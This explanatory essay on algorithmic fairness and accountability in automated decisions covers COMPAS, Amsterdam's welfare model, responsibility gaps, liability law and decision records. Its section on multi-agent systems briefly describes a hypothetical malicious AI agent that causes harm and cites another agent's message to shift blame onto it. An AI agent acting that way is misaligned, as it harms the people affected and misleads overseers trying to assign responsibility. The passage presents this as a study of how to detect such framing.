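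Both sides had their numbers broadly right. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates. But this difference explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual figure was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. After allowing for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating among people who didn't reoffend were still 1.7 times higher for black defendants.

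She also calculated how such a gap affects sentences. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of black and white defendants who don't reoffend will differ by that amount times the difference in false positive rates. Using ProPublica's figures, if the rating added ten months, black defendants who don't reoffend would get sentences about two months longer on average than their white counterparts.

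*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had put together its data. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The benefits example assumed that the office knows who committed fraud, but a real office finds out only about the people it investigates. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem, known as selective labels, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

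This affects some measures more than others. The office can calculate selection rates without knowing anyone's outcome, and it can calculate precision from its investigations of flagged people. If it treated everyone the tool did not flag as innocent, it would calculate false positive rates of 11.8 per cent for A and 5.4 per cent for B. These are close to the true figures of 12.5 and 5.6 per cent because fraud is fairly rare among the people it never checked. But it would calculate a true positive rate of 100 per cent for both groups, because the only frauds on record would be the ones the tool had caught. The office could then report that the groups' true positive rates were equal without learning that the tool misses a quarter of the fraud.

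Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equality among people with known outcomes doesn't guarantee equality in the whole population. Their main example is a bank, which learns whether applicants can repay only if it lends to them. A second model can predict the missing outcomes, but its mistakes distort the measure. If the office has no outcomes for 75 per cent of group A, and the model overstates fraud among those people by 4 percentage points, the estimated base rate for A will be 3 points too high. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a system trained to shrink the measured gap may exploit such mistakes without reducing the real gap.

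Selective labels can make base rates appear to differ when they are the same. If groups A and B each have 1,000 people and a fraud rate of 15 per cent, and the office has investigated a random 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, it will have found 60 frauds in A and 30 in B. Anyone who looked only at the files would conclude that fraud is twice as common in A, and a tool trained on those files would send still more investigators to A.

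The COMPAS data have a related weakness because they record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the gap between the groups' recorded reoffending rates will be larger or smaller than the real gap. So an organisation that attributes its unequal error rates to unequal base rates should first have to show that the groups behave differently, and are not just watched more or less closely.

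Random checks, like the auditor's earlier sample of unflagged claims, are the most direct solution. *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*, in Erasmus Magazine, reports that the Dutch education minister ordered the student finance body DUO to select students for checks by random sample alone, after journalists reported that it was more likely to target students with a migration background. However, random selection alone finds much less fraud. In the benefits example, 375 random checks would uncover about 56 frauds, compared with 225 from the tool's 375 flags, and more than twice as many innocent people would be investigated. Adding a small random sample to the tool's checks would give the office most of the information that fully random selection provides, with far fewer missed frauds and investigations of innocent people.

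### What each measure assumes about justice

Since the measures conflict, choosing one means taking a position on what a fair distribution is.

Someone who favours equal selection rates may regard an investigation as a burden in itself, which groups should share equally. They may also think that the difference in base rates results from earlier unfairness, which the office shouldn't pass on. This view is plausible for hiring, where the law sometimes requires something like equal selection rates. It is harder to defend when the purpose of selection is to find people who have broken a rule, and Chouldechova leaves the measure out of her analysis of reoffending largely for this reason.

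Equal precision fits the view that people should be treated according to the evidence against them, because it makes a flag equally strong evidence against anyone who receives it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that without equal precision, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. But precision describes only the people the tool has flagged, so it does not measure an innocent claimant's chance of being flagged.

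The false positive rate measures the chance that a person who has done nothing wrong is flagged anyway. Comparing this rate across groups reflects the idea that an innocent person should not run a greater risk because other members of her group have done wrong. When a flag brings help, such as a place in a support programme, the true positive rate matters more, because the people with a complaint are those the tool missed. Individual fairness goes back to an older idea, justice as consistency, which *The Fairness Field Guide* traces to Aristotle.

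For a tool whose flags can stop someone's payments, the false positive rate seems to be the best measure of fairness, because people who are wrongly flagged suffer most and deserve it least. Equal rates alone are still a poor target. The office could equalise its rates by wrongly flagging another 63 people in group B, which would raise B's rate to 12.5 per cent and help nobody in A. It would be better to ask first how many innocent people the tool harms, and how badly, and then how that harm is divided between the groups.

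Different measures of fairness sometimes show the same problem, so recognising it does not require deciding which measure is right. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, analysed a Swedish benefits model using data on more than 6,000 people flagged in 2017. The model selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education too often, and innocent people in these groups were also more likely to be flagged than other innocent people. Computer Weekly reported that Sweden's social insurance agency suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened.

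### Injustice that begins outside the tool

All these measures compare a tool's effects on the people it assesses, so they miss what the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustice. In her account, many people and institutions act within accepted rules, mostly without meaning any harm, and together leave some groups exposed to deprivation or domination. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied this idea to algorithms and argues that fairness measures leave out these background conditions because they focus on how benefits and burdens are distributed. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that the impossibility result leaves reformers without a way out only if they look at a single decision in isolation, because they can also change the social conditions behind the decision or reduce how much depends on it.

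Group A's higher base rate might have such a background. Perhaps more of its members work irregular hours, have to report their earnings every week, and give up on a form designed for salaried people. The office would record some of the resulting false statements as fraud. It could then adjust its cut-offs for years and equalise whichever measure it chose without ever examining the form.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks that preventing discrimination means dealing with its deeper causes, not adding some optimisation afterwards.

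A benefits office can't reform the labour market, and it still has to decide which files to open. It can use fairness measures to check whether this week's choices make matters worse. That is a reasonable case for measuring, but a weak reason to stop there, because the office controls some of the structure. It can simplify the form and keep paying people while it investigates them. Continuing payments would make every false positive less harmful in both groups, though the numbers in the table would stay the same.

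A more serious difficulty is that no one is obviously responsible for structural injustice. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs an actor who can be questioned, and if thousands of employers, landlords and officials each contributed a little, it is unclear whom a forum should question. The office may also find it convenient to blame the structure for injustice that resulted from its own form.

### The case against deciding by prediction

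In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further and object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about the person on that basis. Several of their arguments would hold even if every fairness measure came out equal. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because an office can know who is likely to lose a job without knowing what would help. The data often record a poor substitute for what people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict. And people can't easily contest a claim about something that hasn't happened yet. The four conclude that these flaws are common enough that developers should have to show why a given system is legitimate.

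Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, take a more case-by-case approach. They turn the social-science idea of validity, roughly whether a tool measures what it is supposed to measure, into questions for people to discuss when deciding whether to build a tool. Under this approach, some predictive tools could pass.

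A predictive tool can be compared with a caseworker's judgement, but also with selecting cases at random, applying a published rule, or checking everyone lightly. The usual reply to Wang and colleagues is that people predict too. A caseworker who decides that an application looks odd is making a forecast by a method nobody can inspect. Chouldechova refers to a large body of research in which data-driven risk assessments tended to be more accurate than professional judgement. A tool that does better than a caseworker may still be worse than one of the other options.

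The argument also applies to some systems more than others. A fraud tool estimates something that is already true or false, so an investigator can check it and the claimant can produce her payslips. Someone denied bail because of what he might do next year has no comparable evidence. The objection that predictions about the future are hard to contest is therefore much stronger against COMPAS than against the benefits office's fraud tool, while the objection about bad data applies to both. The purpose of a prediction matters too. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies prediction as a way to find people in need, and a mistaken offer of help does less damage than a mistaken accusation.

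### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2019 Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city consulted experts and tested for bias, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It also consulted its Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, and removed some variables because of the council's objections. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the project, writing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent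 of applications were fraudulent.

The city first ran the model on old applications, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
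| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure in the table except the second, by which it was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the third row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent worse off. The false positive rate, in the last row, is a different measure and showed a larger gap. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

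To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more weight to cases in which such a person had not. They did the opposite for Western nationalities. This made the model less likely to associate characteristics common among migrants with errors. On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

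When base rates differ between groups, the theorems rule out equality on certain sets of measures at once, but a better model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the mathematics when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which less bias on one measure always means more on another.

The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation.

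Part of this is easy to explain. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports think the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because dividing 1,600 applications by group and outcome leaves fairly small numbers. Significance tests are designed to deal with this problem. The published accounts also differ on what the city could have learned from the pilot. According to Pulitzer Center's article, caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports write that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

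The project manager wanted about another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The tool's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot had shown otherwise nearly two years before the entry was edited in September 2025.

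Dropping the model was defensible because it failed at its main task as well as on fairness. But the city went back to caseworkers, and by its own analysis their screening was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

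## Assigning responsibility when many people shaped a decision

In Amsterdam, one official ended the pilot and explained himself to the council. Responsibility is usually harder to assign. Suppose the benefits office's tool flags the claimant with irregular hours and the office wrongly stops her money. The provider's data scientists decided which old cases counted as fraud, using software built by another company. The office's director chose the cut-off, a manager decided to stop payments before anyone reads the file, and an investigator took two weeks to open it. Each of them can truthfully say that the outcome also depended on somebody else.

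### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues later asked what machine learning adds to each.

"Many hands" means that so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to tell who should answer for it. Ordinary software already has this problem, because separate teams write its parts and those parts depend on other firms' code. Machine learning adds people who may write none of the product's code. Someone turns a vague aim, such as finding fraud, into something a program can predict. Others collect the data, choose the type of model, compare trained versions and monitor the chosen one in use. Developers also often start from a general-purpose model trained by a large company, and many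 people helped make that model too. If its makers never said clearly what it was suitable for, they may share the blame for a bad use. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, and they recommend auditing each stage of development separately rather than the whole process at once.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people treat errors as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is responsible. Better debugging tools can weaken this excuse by making once unavoidable errors avoidable, but machine learning strengthens it again. A model that recognises skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy will be wrong in 6 per cent of cases even when it performs as promised. Developers would distrust a score of 100 per cent, since it usually means the model has fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. They can therefore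 describe any missed tumour as an expected error. They can also call a bad assumption a bug, such as the assumption that a person's face shows whether they are a criminal.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a part but intended nothing. Machine learning makes the computer a more convincing scapegoat, partly because people describe the systems as intelligent and can blame the mathematics. If a system stays within a guaranteed error rate, its developers may present that rate as a fact about the system, although people decided that it was good enough. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, in which the company attributed the disparity in its scores to the conflict between fairness measures. The conflict is real, but it does not explain why the company satisfied one measure and not another.

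Ownership without liability is the software industry's habit of claiming strong rights over its products while disclaiming responsibility for the harm they do. Providers of machine-learning systems have refused outside audits, citing trade secrecy. Companies also treat data that pass through their servers as their own, although the rules on who is liable for a breach remain unclear. Some companies blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

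All four barriers result from how people make and sell software, so institutions can lower them. Many researchers, for example, have treated discrimination by learned models as a fault for developers to correct rather than an unavoidable effect of biased data. Cooper and colleagues also support strict liability, under which a party pays for certain harms even if nobody shows that it did anything wrong. They would impose it on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Victims would get money without a long search for the culprit, but not necessarily an explanation, and a company might even pay promptly to avoid giving one.

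### Matthias's responsibility gap

Cooper and colleagues mostly assume that someone is to blame, however hard that person is to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes there is nobody to find:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
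2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. So for some of the things such machines do, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

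One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this error need not be a defect. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, and concluded that both morality and law would have to deal with the gap.

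The argument applies less well to many automated decision systems than to the lift. A provider often trains a fraud tool and fixes its settings before selling it, so the tool doesn't change itself during use. How the tool reaches its results may still be obscure, but the provider can test the tool as often as it likes before release.

The third premise also assumes that someone who can't predict a particular error can't control errors at all. The benefits office's improved tool is a counterexample. Its flags are right 60 per cent of the time, so the director knows that about 150 of the 375 flagged people are innocent, though she can't know which ones. If she stops all 375 people's payments anyway, she can hardly say that she couldn't have foreseen an innocent person losing money. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against a particular error.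 That is true, but we regularly blame people for taking risks, such as speeding past a school, even when they don't know who will be hurt.

### Four different gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, and that some of them arise without any learning machine. They call his problem the culpability gap, in which something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies could produce this gap long before they had computers.

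A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software, for example, may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it a public accountability gap when the people who cannot explain themselves hold public office and owe an explanation to a forum. Caseworkers once had much of the discretion in welfare agencies, but digital systems have moved a good deal of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public rarely sees.

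The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. Those who build or use a system may not realise they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effect on privacy is not her concern.

The distinctions are useful because a remedy for one gap may not help with another. At the benefits office, the manager who let payments stop before review may clearly deserve blame, in which case there is no culpability gap. But there is still a gap in public accountability if nobody can tell the claimant why her score was high. Software that explains scores might close that gap, but it would not make the manager more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that a new technical tool or legal rule will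 by itself close all the gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept of a responsibility gap flawed, and proposes replacing it with two concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. Danaher's (2022) *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument. If we can trace the harm to people who are fit to answer for it, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't fit to answer either, no one is a proper target for blame, so there is still no gap.

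*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees that people often act without full knowledge or control, and that if this were enough to remove responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything. But it objects that Tigard does not explain what justifies holding people responsible. It suggests that the practice is justified because it helps people become more responsible. On this view, blaming the manager is worthwhile partly because it teaches her, and others like her, to consider what happens to claimants.

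Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but finds it unclear when they would arise, and thinks they need not worry us much if they do. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is to blame for her negligence, even though she could not have predicted the vehicle's exact movements. She would also be to blame if she had ignored a high risk she knew about, or had meant to cause harm. So a gap can arise only when everyone took proper care, and Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to describe such a case. He also argues that gaps would not encourage carelessness, because careless people could still be blamed, sued for damages and punished.

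This is a strong reply to Matthias, but Königs deliberately leaves out the problem of many hands, which is more common in a benefits office. The provider may have tested its tool properly on last year's claims, and the office may have followed the manual, while neither checked the tool again after the benefit rules changed. Each took reasonable care with its own part, so whether anyone was negligent depends on whose job it was to recheck the tool, which an institution can decide in advance.

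Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that the meaning of the words "responsibility gap" does not allow us to be indifferent to one. The disagreement is largely about wording, because Königs writes that if "gap" already implied a problem, he would say that gaps do not exist.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps, particularly in tragic choices, where every option violates a serious moral claim. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients will wrong somebody, or at least feel that she has, whichever patient she saves. People can pretend that such a choice has a clearly right answer, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt and blame. Each of these responses has drawbacks, but a machine can make the choice without suffering. Danaher thinks we benefit from this only if we resist tracing responsibility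 back to a person afterwards.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let software allocate resources are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated choice is not, much as two parties may reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator. Another objection is that organisations will call a choice tragic to escape blame. Danaher answers that they should have to show openly, before they delegate, that the choice really is tragic, and that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm.

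Even with these safeguards, the argument applies to few of the decisions discussed here. Whether a claimant committed fraud is a question of fact, and answering it does not require anyone to sacrifice one moral claim to another. The argument fits the allocation of scarce housing or hospital treatment better. But Danaher also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable for such choices because it does not show the trade-offs. That would spare officials some distress but deny refused applicants the reasons they are due under procedural justice.

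### Moral crumple zones

When responsibility is hard to place, blame may still fall on someone, often the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of a human operator who had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a light on their control panel had misled them. The light showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed.

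The investigator at the benefits office could easily end up in this position. Suppose she has to review 60 flagged files a day, can't see why the tool flagged them, and has to justify every flag she overrules to her manager. Her signature is on the wrongful suspension, so the office disciplines her, announces that it has dealt with a human error, and keeps the quota and the tool. Disciplining her may still be fair if she ignored payslips that were in front of her, because she had some control over the decision.

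An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that Elish's account leaves out what happens when nothing goes wrong. People in these positions constantly correct mistakes, and others then credit the system for the resulting reliability. If an organisation doesn't count those corrections, it may conclude that the system needs fewer people to watch it.

### Degrees of responsibility

Blaming one person treats responsibility as all or nothing. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that comes in degrees. An actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

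1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on this actor. Those other changes must leave the outcome as it was.

Suppose a panel of three decides by majority whether to end a claim. If the vote is 2–1, either member of the majority could have saved the claim just by voting differently, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The dissenter has a degree of 0. If the vote is 3–0, no member could have changed the result alone, so each could deny having caused the harm under the usual test of whether it would have happened without her. But if one colleague had switched sides, her vote would have been decisive, so k is 1 and each member has a degree of 1/2. On a panel of eleven that voted 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each member has a degree of 1/6.

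These degrees add up to 2 after the 2–1 vote and to 1.5 after the unanimous one, not to 1 as shares would, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to software that recommends films and products. Nine programs each propose items, another step combines the proposals, and a ranking model picks the ten that the user sees. In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* missed a user's top ten. Switching off one program, which had never proposed the film, made no difference by itself. The film was still excluded after three other programs were switched off, but switching off the first program as well brought it into the list. That program had been helping competing films, and its degree of responsibility was 1/4.

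Li and colleagues examined 258,809 user-item pairs and found that, when a component bore some responsibility, switching it off alone revealed this at most 7.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who tests a complex system one part at a time could therefore miss nearly every part that contributed to an outcome.

The formula measures how an outcome depended on people's actions, but leaves out much of what matters for blame, including what they knew. If one member of the 2–1 majority forged a document and the other was deceived by it, both have a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern address part of this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations she thought possible. A member who thought a 3–0 vote 80 per cent likely and a 2–1 vote with her in the majority 20 per cent likely would have a degree of blame of 0.8 × 1/2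 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6.

The formula also does not account for duty or power. It gives the same result for a panel member who was required to read the file and one who attended only so that the panel had enough members, and for a chair who pressed for a particular outcome and a junior colleague who was afraid to oppose him. It covers only the actors the analyst includes. If the analysis begins with the three votes, it leaves out the manager who told the panel to end more claims. Li and colleagues require the auditor to state beforehand which components count, who owns them and what changes are allowed. They add that the result does not establish intent, liability or a remedy.

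### How law assigns liability

The law can assign duties in advance. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system in use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. The Act also requires providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs, which addresses part of the problem of many hands. But these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a fine for breaching them does not compensate the claimant.

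Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is closer to the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues recommend. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive also addresses Matthias's example of the lift manufacturer, because a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold counts in judging whether it is defective.

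The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself to make a manufacturer liable. This excludes most of the harm that automated decision systems do to people. The claimant who lost two months' benefit suffered a financial loss, as did an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused a loan. If the suspension made the claimant clinically depressed, the directive would cover her illness as a kind of harm, but she would still have to show that a fraud score can be defective in the directive's sense, which concerns safety. Other law, such as data protection or discrimination law, may help her more.

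The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have left national rules on fault in place but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Because it relied on national law, it could have helped with losses that product liability leaves out, such as those of a job applicant who suffered discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

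In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every application failed, and he sued Workday in 2023. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions and that discrimination law did not apply to it.

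In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of Mobley v. Workday to continue. It rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants. The judge contrasted such delegation with the use of a spreadsheet that merely applies the employer's own criteria. In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join his claim of age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

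The agency theory is important because a court applying it does not have to choose between an employer and a vendor who blame each other. An employer that delegates screening remains liable for its hiring, and the vendor may become liable too. Vendors would then have a reason to test their products for discrimination, and employers would have no reason to stop testing. The theory applies less clearly to a vendor whose software only produces a score and leaves a recruiter to make a genuine decision, even though the score may have shaped that decision.

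### Tracing harm among AI agents

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several AI agents share a task. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can give instructions to other software. Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud tool with four agents. The first collects a claimant's records, the second assesses them, the third drafts the decision and the fourth checks it. The first agent confuses two people with the same name, and the fourth misses the mistake.

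Methods that have another language model read the log and identify the agent at fault are often wrong. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of these methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent. Du and Chen add that an ordinary log doesn't prove who wrote an entry or whether someone has deleted one, and that the search for a single culprit fails when two agents each did enough to cause the harm or when an agent failed to act.

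In one system, each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect it intends. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a harmful outcome, it discards any message whose effect never reached that outcome and scores the rest with Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm, each scores 1/2. A missing action, such as a checking agent's failure to stop the decision, can also count as a cause. The system then reruns the events without each supposed cause to see whether the harm becomes less likely.

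Du and Chen also show why a high degree of responsibility does not prove guilt. A malicious agent could follow the rule "if the records agent sends a message, do something harmful and cite that message". The records agent's message would then be a cause of the harm, with a degree of 1, even though the records agent had behaved perfectly. Their system therefore reports separately what duties an agent had, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and the breach contributed to the outcome.

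In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, the system's error in assigning responsibility was about a third that of a standard method. A second test used constructed incidents based on public records of robot accidents. The system correctly identified the responsibility planted in these incidents and blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas the language models that served as judges blamed someone every time.

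Its guarantees depend on conditions that a benefits office may not meet. All influence has to pass through the recorded messages, so the system would miss a manager's telephone call. Exact reruns require models that the operator can fix in place. With a commercial model that runs on another company's computers, the system can offer only statistical evidence. Someone must also have written down the duties and defined what counts as a harmful outcome beforehand. Harm is easier to define for a robot that comes too close to a worker than for a benefit decision, which may look normal until the claimant appeals.

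*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that agents take part in accountability themselves. One agent could ask another to explain a failure, then judge the answer and demand a change in how the other agent works. The second agent would have to decide in advance which information to keep in case it was questioned. This could help the checking agent find the confusion between two names before a letter goes out. But an agent has no money to repay the claimant and cannot be summoned before parliament, so the office would still need to name a person who answers for all four.

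## Records and impact assessments

An official who has to answer for a wrongful suspension must first find out what happened. By the time the claimant complains, the provider may have updated the tool and the investigator may have changed jobs. The official's account then depends on the records the office made at the time of the decision and on its assessment of the tool before using it.

### The record of one decision

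Suppose the benefits office's tool scores a claim on the night of 3 March. The score is above the cut-off, so the payment software stops the claimant's money a minute later. An investigator opens the file on 17 March and upholds the suspension. A useful record of these events has seven entries.

| Entry | Example | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Earnings of €1,150, €640 and €1,380, from payroll returns | Did the tool have the right facts, and if not, who supplied the wrong ones? |
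| Model version | 2.3 | Would the same tool give the same score again? |
| Cut-off | 0.56 | Did the office treat her like everyone else that day? |
| Output | 0.61, flagged | Did the investigator follow the tool or overrule it? |
| Official's action | Suspension upheld, with the investigator's name | Who decided? |
| Times | Scored 02:14, suspended 02:15, file opened two weeks later | Did anyone look before the money stopped? |
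| Reason | "Earnings differ from declaration" | What would she have to disprove? |

The times are the most damaging entries in this case because they show that the suspension was fully automated when it took effect, whatever the office's manual says about human review. If the log recorded only the date of the final decision, the office could honestly report that an investigator had reviewed every suspension.

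An expert who has both the input data and the model version can rerun the tool, correct the earnings and see whether the mistake made a difference. If the provider overwrote version 2.3 in June, a rerun shows only what the new version would have done. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive guards against this by requiring departments that use proprietary software to keep every released version and retain the right to test it.

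When the investigator upholds the suspension in March, she has to record her reason then. A reason that a lawyer writes for a tribunal in September may be a good argument for the suspension, but it is poor evidence of why she upheld it.

The log should also record claims that the tool passed over, so that people can later check what it missed. It should continue after the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from the source data through the decision and its effects to the feedback that follows. For the claimant, the chain might end with a tribunal's reversal and €90 in late-rent charges. If the office never records the reversal, developers may train the next version of the tool on her file as a confirmed case of fraud.

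A log describes individual decisions, so an auditor also needs a description of the system. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a scorecard with 56 criteria in a four-by-four grid. The rows are data, model, code and the whole system, and the columns are development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The card is meant to present the results of a formal audit, which makes it more demanding than a self-assessment by the office.

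### Showing that nobody changed the rule

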